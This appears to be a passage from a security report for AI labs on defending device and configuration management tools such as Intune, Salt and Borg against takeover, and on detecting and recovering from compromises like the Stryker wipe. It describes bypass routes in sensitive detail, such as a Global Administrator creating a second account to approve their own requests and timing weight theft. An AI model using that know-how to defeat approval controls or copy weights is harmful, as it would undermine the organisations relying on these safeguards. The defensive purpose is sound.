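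Setup mistakes can also weaken the control. If the approver group is an unsupported type, Intune doesn't recognise its members and shows no error. An organisation that protects role changes before giving the approver group its own role can create a deadlock, because assigning that role then needs an approval that nobody can yet give. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the policy for role changes, finish the assignments and recreate the policy. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* warns that putting the wrong accounts in the approver group could let unauthorised scripts or apps through.

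Until June 2026, Intune's Multi Admin Approval applied only to requests made by people. A program with its own credentials could change apps or wipe devices without approval, and so could anyone who stole those credentials. Reinhard (2026), in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls*, reports that Microsoft extended the approval requirement to programs in that month's release. A program now has to submit a justification, wait for a person to approve the request, and send it again with an approval code. Programs cannot approve requests.

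The new rule broke some software that keeps apps up to date. In a test described in Patch My PC's *Intune Multi Admin Approval*, a program uploaded a new app but failed at the last step because its request had no justification. Patch My PC, which sells such software, solved the problem by having its product excluded from approval. A second administrator has to approve each exclusion, but afterwards anyone with the excluded program's credentials can make the protected changes alone. Reinhard therefore advises keeping the list of exclusions short and protecting these programs like privileged accounts. Patch My PC also noticed an option to exclude individual users, which deserves even more caution.

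### An intruder who can create administrators

Reinhard explains that Multi Admin Approval for wipes gives no protection against a compromised Global Administrator, who can create a second account, add it to the approver group and approve their own requests. Reinhard also writes that approval would have stopped the Stryker attack "dead in its tracks", but according to BleepingComputer's source, the attacker had a Global Administrator account. If that is correct, approval would probably have added a few steps to the attack without preventing it.

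Microsoft's rule that Global Administrators also need approval doesn't solve this. Intune checks that two different accounts took part but can't verify that they belong to different people. The approver group is managed in Entra ID, and Intune's approval policies don't protect its membership. Reinhard also suggests that a Global Administrator could edit the approval policies directly, but Microsoft requires a second approval for those edits, so the route through a new account is more convincing.

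An organisation can make this route harder by having very few Global Administrators, requiring approval to activate the role and raising an alert whenever the approver group changes. These measures help most before an intruder has an active Global Administrator session, because a Global Administrator can also change the activation rules. The alert should go somewhere the Global Administrators can't delete it.

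It is more reliable to keep the power to appoint approvers outside the system they supervise. Mandiant recommends separating administrative logins for infrastructure such as vCenter from the company's main identity system, so that an intruder who can create company accounts can't automatically create infrastructure administrators. For the most sensitive changes, a lab could give each approver a hardware signing key and have the hosts check for its signature. A Global Administrator then couldn't produce a valid approval by creating new accounts.

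### Signed changes that each host verifies

In the usual design, a host checks that an instruction came from its management server and then runs it. With host-verified changes, the host also checks that the right people approved the contents. After an engineer proposes a change and someone else reviews it, a signing system separate from the management server signs the exact files. The signature should also cover which hosts may apply the change, a version number and an expiry date. The management server delivers the package, and a small program on each host uses a locally stored public key to check the signature before running anything.

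Requiring commands to be signed with a key kept on another system would have blocked the commands that attackers sent through the Salt masters in 2020. The attackers could make a master broadcast any command, but they couldn't have signed it without that key.

Signature checks that look similar can protect against different things. A Salt minion can check its master's signature, but this only proves that the command came from the master, so it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the master. Signing Puppet code in its repository doesn't protect the host from a compromised server either, because the server compiles the code into a catalog and could put something else in it. Ansible's pull mode comes closer, because each host fetches its playbook from a repository and can refuse to run it if the latest commit has no valid signature.

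The verifying program has to be the only way to change the host. If the host also accepts root logins over SSH, or runs an agent that takes direct commands, an attacker can use those to bypass the signature check. The management server also must not be able to replace the public key. Without the version number and expiry date, an attacker could resend an old, properly signed change that brings back a flaw. Signing only the label on a container image (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) is not enough because, as the payments company Block points out, the label may later point to something other than what people reviewed.

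Signatures can't protect a host from something that controls the hardware beneath it. Armory Castle read virtual disks from the physical server, and no check inside the virtual machine would have prevented that. Signatures also don't help if a reviewer approves malicious code by mistake, because every host will then accept it.

An organisation can require its own signature on management commands more easily on Linux servers than on laptops. Apple and Microsoft build device management into their operating systems, which carry out a wipe command from the enrolled service without checking for that signature. So for laptops and phones, the organisation has to rely on controls in the console.

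### Limiting how fast a change spreads

Staged rollout sends a change to a few hosts first and to the others later if nothing goes wrong. As with vendors' updates, this catches accidents better than quiet backdoors. An intruder who controls the server may be able to skip the stages, but the signing system can prevent that by issuing a separate signature for each group of hosts. A lab should put the hosts that hold its model weights in the last group, so that a malicious change has to get through less valuable machines before it reaches them.

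A limit on mass actions restricts how many machines someone can affect in a given time. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) describes such a limit in Workspace ONE, a rival to Intune. The organisation sets a threshold, for example 10 wipes in 20 minutes. If administrators or automated rules exceed it, the system holds further wipes and deletions and emails the people in charge, who can accept or reject the held actions.

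The arithmetic is favourable. The Stryker attacker erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, according to BleepingComputer. At 50 wipes an hour, the same attack would have taken

80,000 ÷ 50 = 1,600 hours,

or about 67 days. In three hours the attacker would have erased 150 devices, fewer than 0.2% of the total. But a limit only buys time for someone to respond. Over a weekend of 60 hours with nobody watching, an intruder could still erase 3,000 devices at that rate.

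The limit also has to count devices across all accounts. If it applies to each account separately, an intruder who creates 100 accounts can finish in 16 hours. If it counts commands, one script sent to the whole company counts once. An administrator with enough rights can also release the held wipes or turn the limit off. WWT's *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap*, an article by a technology reseller, recommends an immediate alert if anyone does that.

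A limit on mass actions barely helps against theft. A thief who wants model weights may need only one command on one host that has a full copy. If the weights are split across eight hosts, a limit of 50 actions an hour still lets the thief reach all eight at once. Lowering the limit to one action an hour would delay the thief by seven hours but make the tool almost useless for ordinary work.

It makes more sense to limit how much data can leave. If a lab allowed only 10 gigabytes a day out of its training cluster, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 200 days. Mandiant recommends restricting outgoing connections from all servers, starting with management systems and those that hold the most valuable data. The cap also has to cover the management tools' connections, since an EDR console can fetch files over a connection the firewall allows.

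### Controls against the four kinds of takeover

The table assumes that the stolen credentials belong to an ordinary console administrator, not a Global Administrator, and that the insider acts alone.

| Control | Flaw in the server | Stolen credentials | Compromised provider | Malicious insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Strong against outsiders who can't connect | Some, if the thief is outside | Little, because the provider has an approved connection | None |
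| Administrative workstations | Little | Strong, if the console rejects other computers | Some, if the provider's staff must use them too | None |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | None | Strong, except against stolen sessions and resets | Little | None |
| Just-in-time access | None | Some | Some, if the customer grants each session | Some, if another person approves |
| Narrow roles | None | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, if the customer sets the roles | Limits the damage |
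| Approval inside the console | None, if the flaw bypasses the console's checks | Strong | Strong only if the customer approves and the provider can't change the rules | Strong |
| Signatures checked on the host | Strong | Strong | Strong, if the provider can't sign alone | Strong, if another person must sign |
| Staged rollout | None, if the attacker can skip stages | Some, against visible damage | Some, against visible damage | Some, against visible damage |
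| Limits on mass actions | None, unless another system enforces them | Strong against mass wipes, little against theft | The same, if the provider can't lift them | Strong against mass wipes, little against theft |

The same two people can review the same change whether the control is approval inside the console or a signature checked on the host. The two controls differ most when an attacker exploits a flaw in the server. The console's approval step is part of the software the attacker has taken over, so the attacker can bypass it. A host that requires a signature rejects the attacker's unsigned command, even though it comes from the genuine server.

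The same reasoning applies to a compromised provider. If the provider runs the console and its own technicians approve each other's work, an attacker who controls the provider can both request and approve a change. If the customer holds the signing key, the attacker can still propose changes but can't make the hosts accept them.

Host-verified signatures perform best in the table, but a lab can't rely on them alone because they only control changes to a host. They don't stop someone from reading a password stored on the management server or copying weights from cloud storage. They are most valuable on hosts that hold model weights, where the number of machines is manageable and a single unauthorised command could be enough for theft. For laptops, requiring approval and limiting wipes are easier to introduce and address the more likely damage.

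### Reviewed code in production at Google

Google has applied a related approach to Borg, its cluster manager, which starts more than four billion containers a week (Lees and Chuvakin, *How Google Does It*, 2025). Under the default rules, an engineer can't put a program into production without another person's review. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the process as of May 2024.

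At least one engineer other than the author must approve most source code. An isolated build system then compiles it and produces a signed record of the sources and settings used. Configuration goes through the same review, so nobody can quietly change how a program runs by altering its launch options. When someone tries to start the program, Borg's central controller checks its review and build history against the rules for that service. If the program passes, the controller gives it a certificate that identifies it to other services.

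The certificate makes the check harder to avoid. Someone who starts an unreviewed program by another route doesn't get a certificate for it, so services that hold sensitive data can reject its requests. An AI lab could design its weight store to release weights only to programs with such a certificate. But an intruder with root on a host that is already running an approved program might still steal that program's credentials or read the weights from memory.

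Google's check runs in the central controller, not on each host, so it belongs in the table between console approval and host-verified signatures. It stops an engineer or someone using a stolen account from deploying unreviewed code, but an intruder who took over the controller might be able to bypass it. Google protects Borg with its strictest access rules and separately uses dedicated hardware to check that each machine starts with the intended software.

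Google has replaced most direct logins to running machines with proxies, which are programs that run commands on an engineer's behalf. A proxy runs harmless commands immediately, requires another person's approval for risky ones, and can limit how often someone runs them. On some machines, a small program accepts commands only from a proxy that the security team operates. This reduces what an attacker can do with an engineer's stolen account, but it makes the proxy a tier-zero system.

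The rules have exceptions that matter to an AI lab. Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine learning code, so it uses other controls there, which it doesn't describe. It also accepts that the process can slow early development and experiments, so some work always runs without it. Google tries to keep that work off the machines that run its critical services. A lab whose researchers change their training code many times a day would have the same difficulty requiring review on the hosts that hold its weights.

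Google hasn't said in these descriptions how many attacks or mistakes the system has stopped. It calls temporary access to its most sensitive roles exceedingly rare but gives no number. Researchers have measured how well second factors protect ordinary accounts, but apparently no one has published measurements of how much approval, host-verified signatures or mass-action limits reduce takeovers of management tools. The argument for these controls is based on how they work and what attackers did in known incidents.

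### What the controls cost

Approval slows down urgent work. Intune doesn't notify approvers about new requests, so Microsoft advises administrators to contact them directly. Reinhard suggests using the audit log to notify approvers automatically. Even with notifications, if an administrator needs to remove a vulnerable program from every laptop at 3 am, the organisation needs an approver on call or has to accept the delay. Patch My PC warns that delaying patches can itself become a security risk. It sells patching software, so it has an interest in saying this, but attackers exploited the vCenter and N-central flaws quickly, which supports the point.

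Too many requests also lead people to approve without reading. If a patching tool submits 60 changes a day and a careful review takes five minutes, the reviews take five hours a day. Few teams will keep that up, and an intruder's request could be approved with the rest. It is better to require approval only for changes that could do serious harm. Google further reduces the number of requests by giving teams narrow tools for routine tasks and auditing requests for special access to see which ones better tools could have prevented.

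The controls add systems that need maintenance, such as administrative workstations, signing systems and command proxies, all of which need patches. A flaw in the signing system could be worse than one in the management server, because every host trusts its signatures. Lees and Chuvakin describe enforcing deployment rules across teams with different tools as a huge challenge, and they often prefer to have one central team set the standards. A small lab may be safer maintaining three controls well than running all nine.

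Emergency accounts are the hardest weakness to avoid, because someone needs another way in if the identity system fails or the approvers are unreachable. Organisations often exempt these accounts from their usual sign-in rules so that they still work in those situations. An intruder who finds the password to one can bypass most of the controls in the table.

Microsoft advises organisations to document an emergency route and review every change made through it. Google's engineers can override the code check in an emergency, but they must give a reason, and the system notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. For Google's most critical services, even emergency access needs another person's approval, unless Google has locked itself out. Google keeps the login keys for that situation offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and records everything done with them.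 A lab can copy much of this cheaply by storing its emergency keys in a safe that takes two people to open and treating any unexpected use as a break-in.

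## Detection and recovery when the management tool is compromised

Some attackers will get past whichever controls a lab chooses. After an ordinary break-in, the security team looks for unfamiliar programs, reads the logs and uses its management tools to clean every machine. An intruder who controls the management tool can interfere with all this work. Their commands look like normal administration, the tool's logs may be incomplete or false, and they can see, cancel or change any repair job the team sends through the console.

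### Detection that doesn't rely on the tool

A lab can protect its management server's logs by immediately copying each entry to a store that other people administer. An intruder who takes over the server can then falsify later entries but not the ones already copied. The store needs its own login system and must not run the management tool's agent, because the intruder could use the agent to delete the copies. Huntress began investigating an intrusion into a fully patched N-central server on 4 September, but the server had already overwritten its logs. A separate store might have shown which flaw the intruder had used.

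The copied logs may still be incomplete, because an intruder who exploits a flaw may be able to send commands without leaving a normal record. So each host should also record what runs as root and send that record to the same store. The lab can compare both records with its list of approved changes, which should specify the files each change will run, on which hosts and when. If a training host runs a script that matches no approved change, someone should find out why, even if the script came from the genuine server.

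This comparison could have exposed the HPE intrusion, in which only the provider knew which scripts it had ordered. A customer can require its provider to register every change in the customer's own system, so that the customer can check a script without asking the provider.

The comparison will produce false alarms, because people forget to register urgent repairs. Suppose 1% of legitimate jobs have no matching approval. If the weight hosts run 400 jobs a day, the team has four false alarms to investigate each day. If the whole company runs 40,000, the team has 400 and will soon stop looking, so the lab should start with the weight hosts.

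Some changes, such as a new administrator, API token or antivirus exclusion, are rare enough to justify an alert every time. If BleepingComputer's source is right, such an alert could have warned Stryker of the new Global Administrator account before the wipe began, though probably not long before. The alert should reach an on-call person by a route that the company's administrators can't change, since Octo Tempest has deleted security emails from its victims' mailboxes.

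Microsoft recommends that servers block all outgoing connections that haven't been explicitly approved. The HPE intruders searched for internal servers with internet access before installing their tunnels, so this rule would have given them fewer servers to choose from. It suits weight hosts well because they need to reach few destinations. The network equipment should enforce the rule and raise the alert, since an intruder with root on a host can change the host's own firewall.

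A thief may also move data through other machines. The HPE intruders had a program that copied stolen passwords to shared folders inside the network, in a file named like an image, and could also email them out. Model weights are too large to email, but a thief could first copy them to a less protected internal server. The lab should therefore measure how much data each weight host sends, including to machines inside the company.

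### The order of recovery

Order matters because an intruder who still controls one system can undo repairs to everything below it. The lab should:

1. cut the management server off from its hosts;
2. take back the identity systems;
3. treat every managed host as suspect and look for access that doesn't depend on the tool;
4. rebuild the server from trusted media;
5. replace its keys;
6. re-enrol the hosts.

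A self-hosted server should be disconnected from the network but left switched on, because its memory may contain evidence. The lab should also block the server's address near the hosts, in case the intruder has a second route to it. The customer can't disconnect a vendor's cloud console, so they have to cancel administrators' sessions and API tokens, block new sign-ins and ask the vendor to suspend the account. Blocking the agents' traffic at the office firewall also helps, but it doesn't protect laptops at home. A laptop that was off during the attack may receive a queued wipe command when it next connects.

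### Taking back the identity systems

Microsoft's incident responders have a playbook for evicting Octo Tempest, described on the company's security blog (rpeckham, 2024, *Octo Tempest*). It begins with Entra ID and one or two emergency accounts that still work when the normal sign-in rules fail. Responders then create new administrator accounts and remove the old ones' permissions.

Attackers may also have access that survives a password reset. Entra ID can accept logins authenticated by another organisation's server, an arrangement called federation. Octo Tempest adds its own server and can then log in as any employee, even if the victim requires a second factor. Responders can stop it from creating new logins this way by changing one setting, but they have to know to look for it. They also review application permissions, recent changes to cloud firewalls, and every phone or key that employees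 registered as a second factor during the intrusion.

According to rpeckham, Entra ID automatically exempts the administrator who creates a new sign-in rule from that rule, so responders have to remove the exemption afterwards.

The playbook also calls for turning on Multi Admin Approval in Intune to stop a compromised administrator from doing further damage during the recovery, such as deploying ransomware at scale, which Octo Tempest has done through Intune. Approval helps only once responders have removed the intruder's Global Administrator accounts.

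For Active Directory, responders restore one good domain controller per domain in an isolated network. They reset its most important passwords, build new domain controllers beside it and then retire the restored one. They twice reset the password of the account that signs login tickets, because the directory still accepts tickets signed with the previous password. They also empty the privileged groups and create new tier 0 accounts for the few people who need them.

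Microsoft's responders prefer the old tier model at this stage, even though Microsoft has officially replaced it with the enterprise access model. rpeckham explains that the newer model can take months or years to map out and implement, whereas an organisation can introduce the tiers quickly and automate part of the work. In the playbook, the newer model is a goal for after the emergency.

Recovery should sometimes start on premises, although the playbook starts in the cloud. Microsoft's *Protecting customers from Octo Tempest attacks across multiple industries* (2025) reports that Octo Tempest had begun to attack on-premises accounts and servers before moving to the cloud. If the on-premises and cloud directories synchronise, an intruder who keeps control of one may be able to retake the other. Responders should first secure whichever directory the intruder controls, and pause synchronisation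 until both are clean.

After a company resets everyone's password, employees who don't know their new passwords will call the help desk, whose staff may not know theirs either. An attacker can also call, pretending to be an employee. rpeckham suggests having callers show a work badge on a video call. Attackers can fake video, so an in-person check is safer for the few people with access to tier zero.

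### Finding access that outlasts the tool

The management server could have run anything on the hosts it controlled, so a clean log doesn't prove that a host is clean. Investigators also have to search machines the tool never managed. In the HPE intrusion, the attackers used an ordinary Windows feature to spread their tunnels from the web servers to other machines. Forrester advises scanning all of an organisation's systems after an attack like the one on Stryker, not just the enrolled devices.

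Removing the first malicious file may not end the attackers' access. On the HPE victim's web servers, the attackers used one web shell to alter a legitimate page so that it loaded a second, which still worked after the first was deleted. Microsoft's timeline shows these attackers returning to their earlier access points after the first detection. The N-central intruders could have used their tunnels to do the same.

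Reinstalling hosts is usually better than inspecting them. If a specialist needs two hours to check a host, 1,000 hosts take 2,000 hours, or five weeks for ten people. Reinstalling from a signed image takes mostly machine time, and the lab doesn't have to find every hidden file. The lab should first copy a sample of disks for the investigation. Reinstalling doesn't remove malicious firmware, so the lab also needs to check the firmware and BMCs of hosts that hold model weights.

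### Rebuilding the server and replacing its keys

A backup of the management server may contain the intruder's changes. The HPE attackers installed their first password-stealing component on a domain controller by day 14, and Microsoft's responders arrived on day 123. If the victim had kept backups for 90 days, the oldest would have dated from day 33 and contained the component.

It is safer to install the server's software from the vendor's signed copy, on hardware with a reinstalled operating system or on a new virtual machine. The lab can then restore the configuration code from a version that predates the intrusion and have two people review every change made after that version. If nobody knows when the intrusion began, the two reviewers have to check all the code that will run on weight hosts.

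The lab should create new keys only on the new server, because an intruder on the old one could copy them too. The credentials to replace include the SSH keys, the server's private key, its certificate authority, API tokens and any passwords in its database. Hosts also have to stop accepting the old keys. Since Octo Tempest targets password vaults, the playbook tells responders to check which stored secrets the group opened and replace them.

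Some keys are very hard to replace. Windows domain controllers hold a backup key for DPAPI, the feature that encrypts users' saved secrets. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in a reader's comment under rpeckham's post, there is no officially supported way to change this key. If an attacker has taken it, Microsoft recommends creating a new domain and moving all users there. A Microsoft employee replied that the playbook is meant for rapid recovery and that a new domain would probably follow.

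The lab can then re-enrol the reinstalled hosts, starting with a small group. Each image should already contain the new server's public key, so a host doesn't trust the first machine that responds under the server's name. Old hosts have to stay off the new network until the lab has reinstalled them, since one infected machine could let the intruder back in.

### Stryker's recovery and losses

Stryker's recovery shows how long this can take at a large company. The timeline comes from Stryker's customer updates, Healthcare Dive's report on when operations resumed, and MedTech Dive's account of the July earnings call.

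| Date in 2026 | State of the recovery |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attack disrupts ordering, manufacturing and shipping |
| 15 March | Sales representatives arrange manual orders where they can |
| 23 March | Stryker says it has removed the intruder and is restarting factories |
| First week of April | Operations resume |
| 30 July | Stryker still has a backlog, and expects it to be manageable by the end of September |

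The main disruption therefore lasted three to four weeks. Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report to the financial regulator, says manufacturing resumed "shortly after" the attack. Chief executive Kevin Lobo told investors in July that the company had been "knocked out for almost an entire month". Both may be true if some factories restarted early, but Lobo's description is closer to what customers experienced.

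Stryker restored its ordering and shipping systems first and prioritized factories according to patients' needs. It planned extra shifts to clear one business's backlog. In Britain, the National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stryker said in its 23 March update that its staff had to "regain access" to the company's systems, which suggests that the attacker had locked out at least some administrators. The updates don't explain how Stryker rebuilt its Intune service or reinstalled the erased devices.

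Stryker hasn't published a total cost, but its accounts allow a rough estimate of one part. Higher manufacturing and supply costs reduced its gross profit margin by two percentage points in the first quarter, and Stryker attributes the increase mainly to idle production time after the attack. On sales of $6.02 billion, two points come to

0.02 × $6.02 billion = about $120 million.

This covers only the period to 31 March and leaves out delayed sales and most of the repair work. Stryker (2026) reported first-quarter sales growth of 2.4%, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, against a full-year forecast of 8.0% to 9.5%. The gap between 2.4% and 8% is worth roughly $330 million in the quarter, although the attack may not explain all of it. Customers had only postponed many of the missing purchases, and Stryker (2026) reported growth of 9.0% in the second quarter.

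In July, after operations had resumed, finance chief Preston Wells told investors that Stryker was still paying for manufacturing losses and IT repairs. Its accounts also show "other charges" of $23 million in the first quarter and $70 million in the second, far more than a year earlier. The accounts don't link these charges to the attack, so they shouldn't be counted as part of its cost.

Forrester points out that a wipe can also destroy files that employees keep only on their devices, a loss that accounts may not show. A company may need a long time to discover which files are gone. For a lab, these could include a researcher's only notes on an experiment.

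### Whether to switch the console off

Switching the console off removes the intruder's easiest way to reach every host, but also the defenders' easiest way to patch, isolate and monitor machines. Alspach reports that Huntress advised N-central users in August to consider taking exposed servers offline until they could install the fix and restrict access. N-able took its hosted servers offline on 9 November, after Bales published the 33 alleged flaws, which left MSPs without their usual tool in an emergency.

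If an intruder is using the console to do damage, the lab should switch it off at once. The Stryker attacker erased about 440 devices a minute, by BleepingComputer's count, so ten minutes of discussion would have let the attacker erase about 4,400 more. A day without routine patching is unlikely to do comparable harm.

The choice is harder when the intruder is quiet, because shutting down the console alerts them, and they may then use a tunnel to copy whatever they can or destroy evidence. The lab should first block outgoing traffic from the weight hosts, then cut off the console and the intruder's known accounts at the same time. If it can't block the traffic within minutes, it should cut off the console anyway, because waiting gives the intruder more time with full control.

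When a vendor announces a serious flaw and the lab has no sign of an intruder, restricting access to the server to a few administrative workstations may be enough until the fix arrives. If too many managed hosts need to connect for that to work, the lab should switch the server off. Either way, the lab must still check for earlier break-ins, since attackers had used a vCenter flaw for months before the fix.

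Deciding whether to shut down a compromised management tool is easier for a lab with a separate management server for its weight hosts. The lab can switch off the company's console without interrupting training, or shut down the cluster's server while everyone else keeps working. Independent logging also helps, because defenders can still see what the hosts are doing after either shutdown.

### What a lab must be able to do without it

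The most urgent task is to isolate the hosts that store the model weights. A thief can copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The on-call team should be able to close the cluster's outside connections at the network switches well within that time, using accounts that depend on neither the management tool nor the company's identity provider. Someone in the data centre should also know which cables to disconnect.

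The team also has to be able to stop jobs. It can normally do this through the job scheduler, but an intruder with root on the hosts may have altered the scheduler or its programs. The team can also switch servers off through their BMCs, if the BMC network and passwords are separate from the tool. Cutting the power erases evidence in memory and any training since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, the lost training averages half an hour, which is a small loss if a thief is copying the weights.

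The lab will also need a few things it prepared in advance:

- an offline copy of its signed images and installation software;
- a way to log in to a host directly and install an urgent fix by hand;
- a current list of hosts, their owners and the weights they store;
- printed phone numbers for the people who can authorise a shutdown.

Microsoft warns that Octo Tempest impersonates security chiefs and incident response firms. During an emergency, staff may be more likely than usual to give a password to a stranger who claims to be from the response team. They should call back on a printed phone number before acting on any request for access.

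These emergency routes are control paths to the weights, so they belong in tier zero and need the same two-person rules as the lab's other emergency keys. The lab should rehearse with the console and the company's identity provider switched off, and time how long the team takes to isolate the weight hosts and stop every job. A rehearsal can reveal problems before a real incident, such as a switch password stored in a vault that uses the company's normal login.
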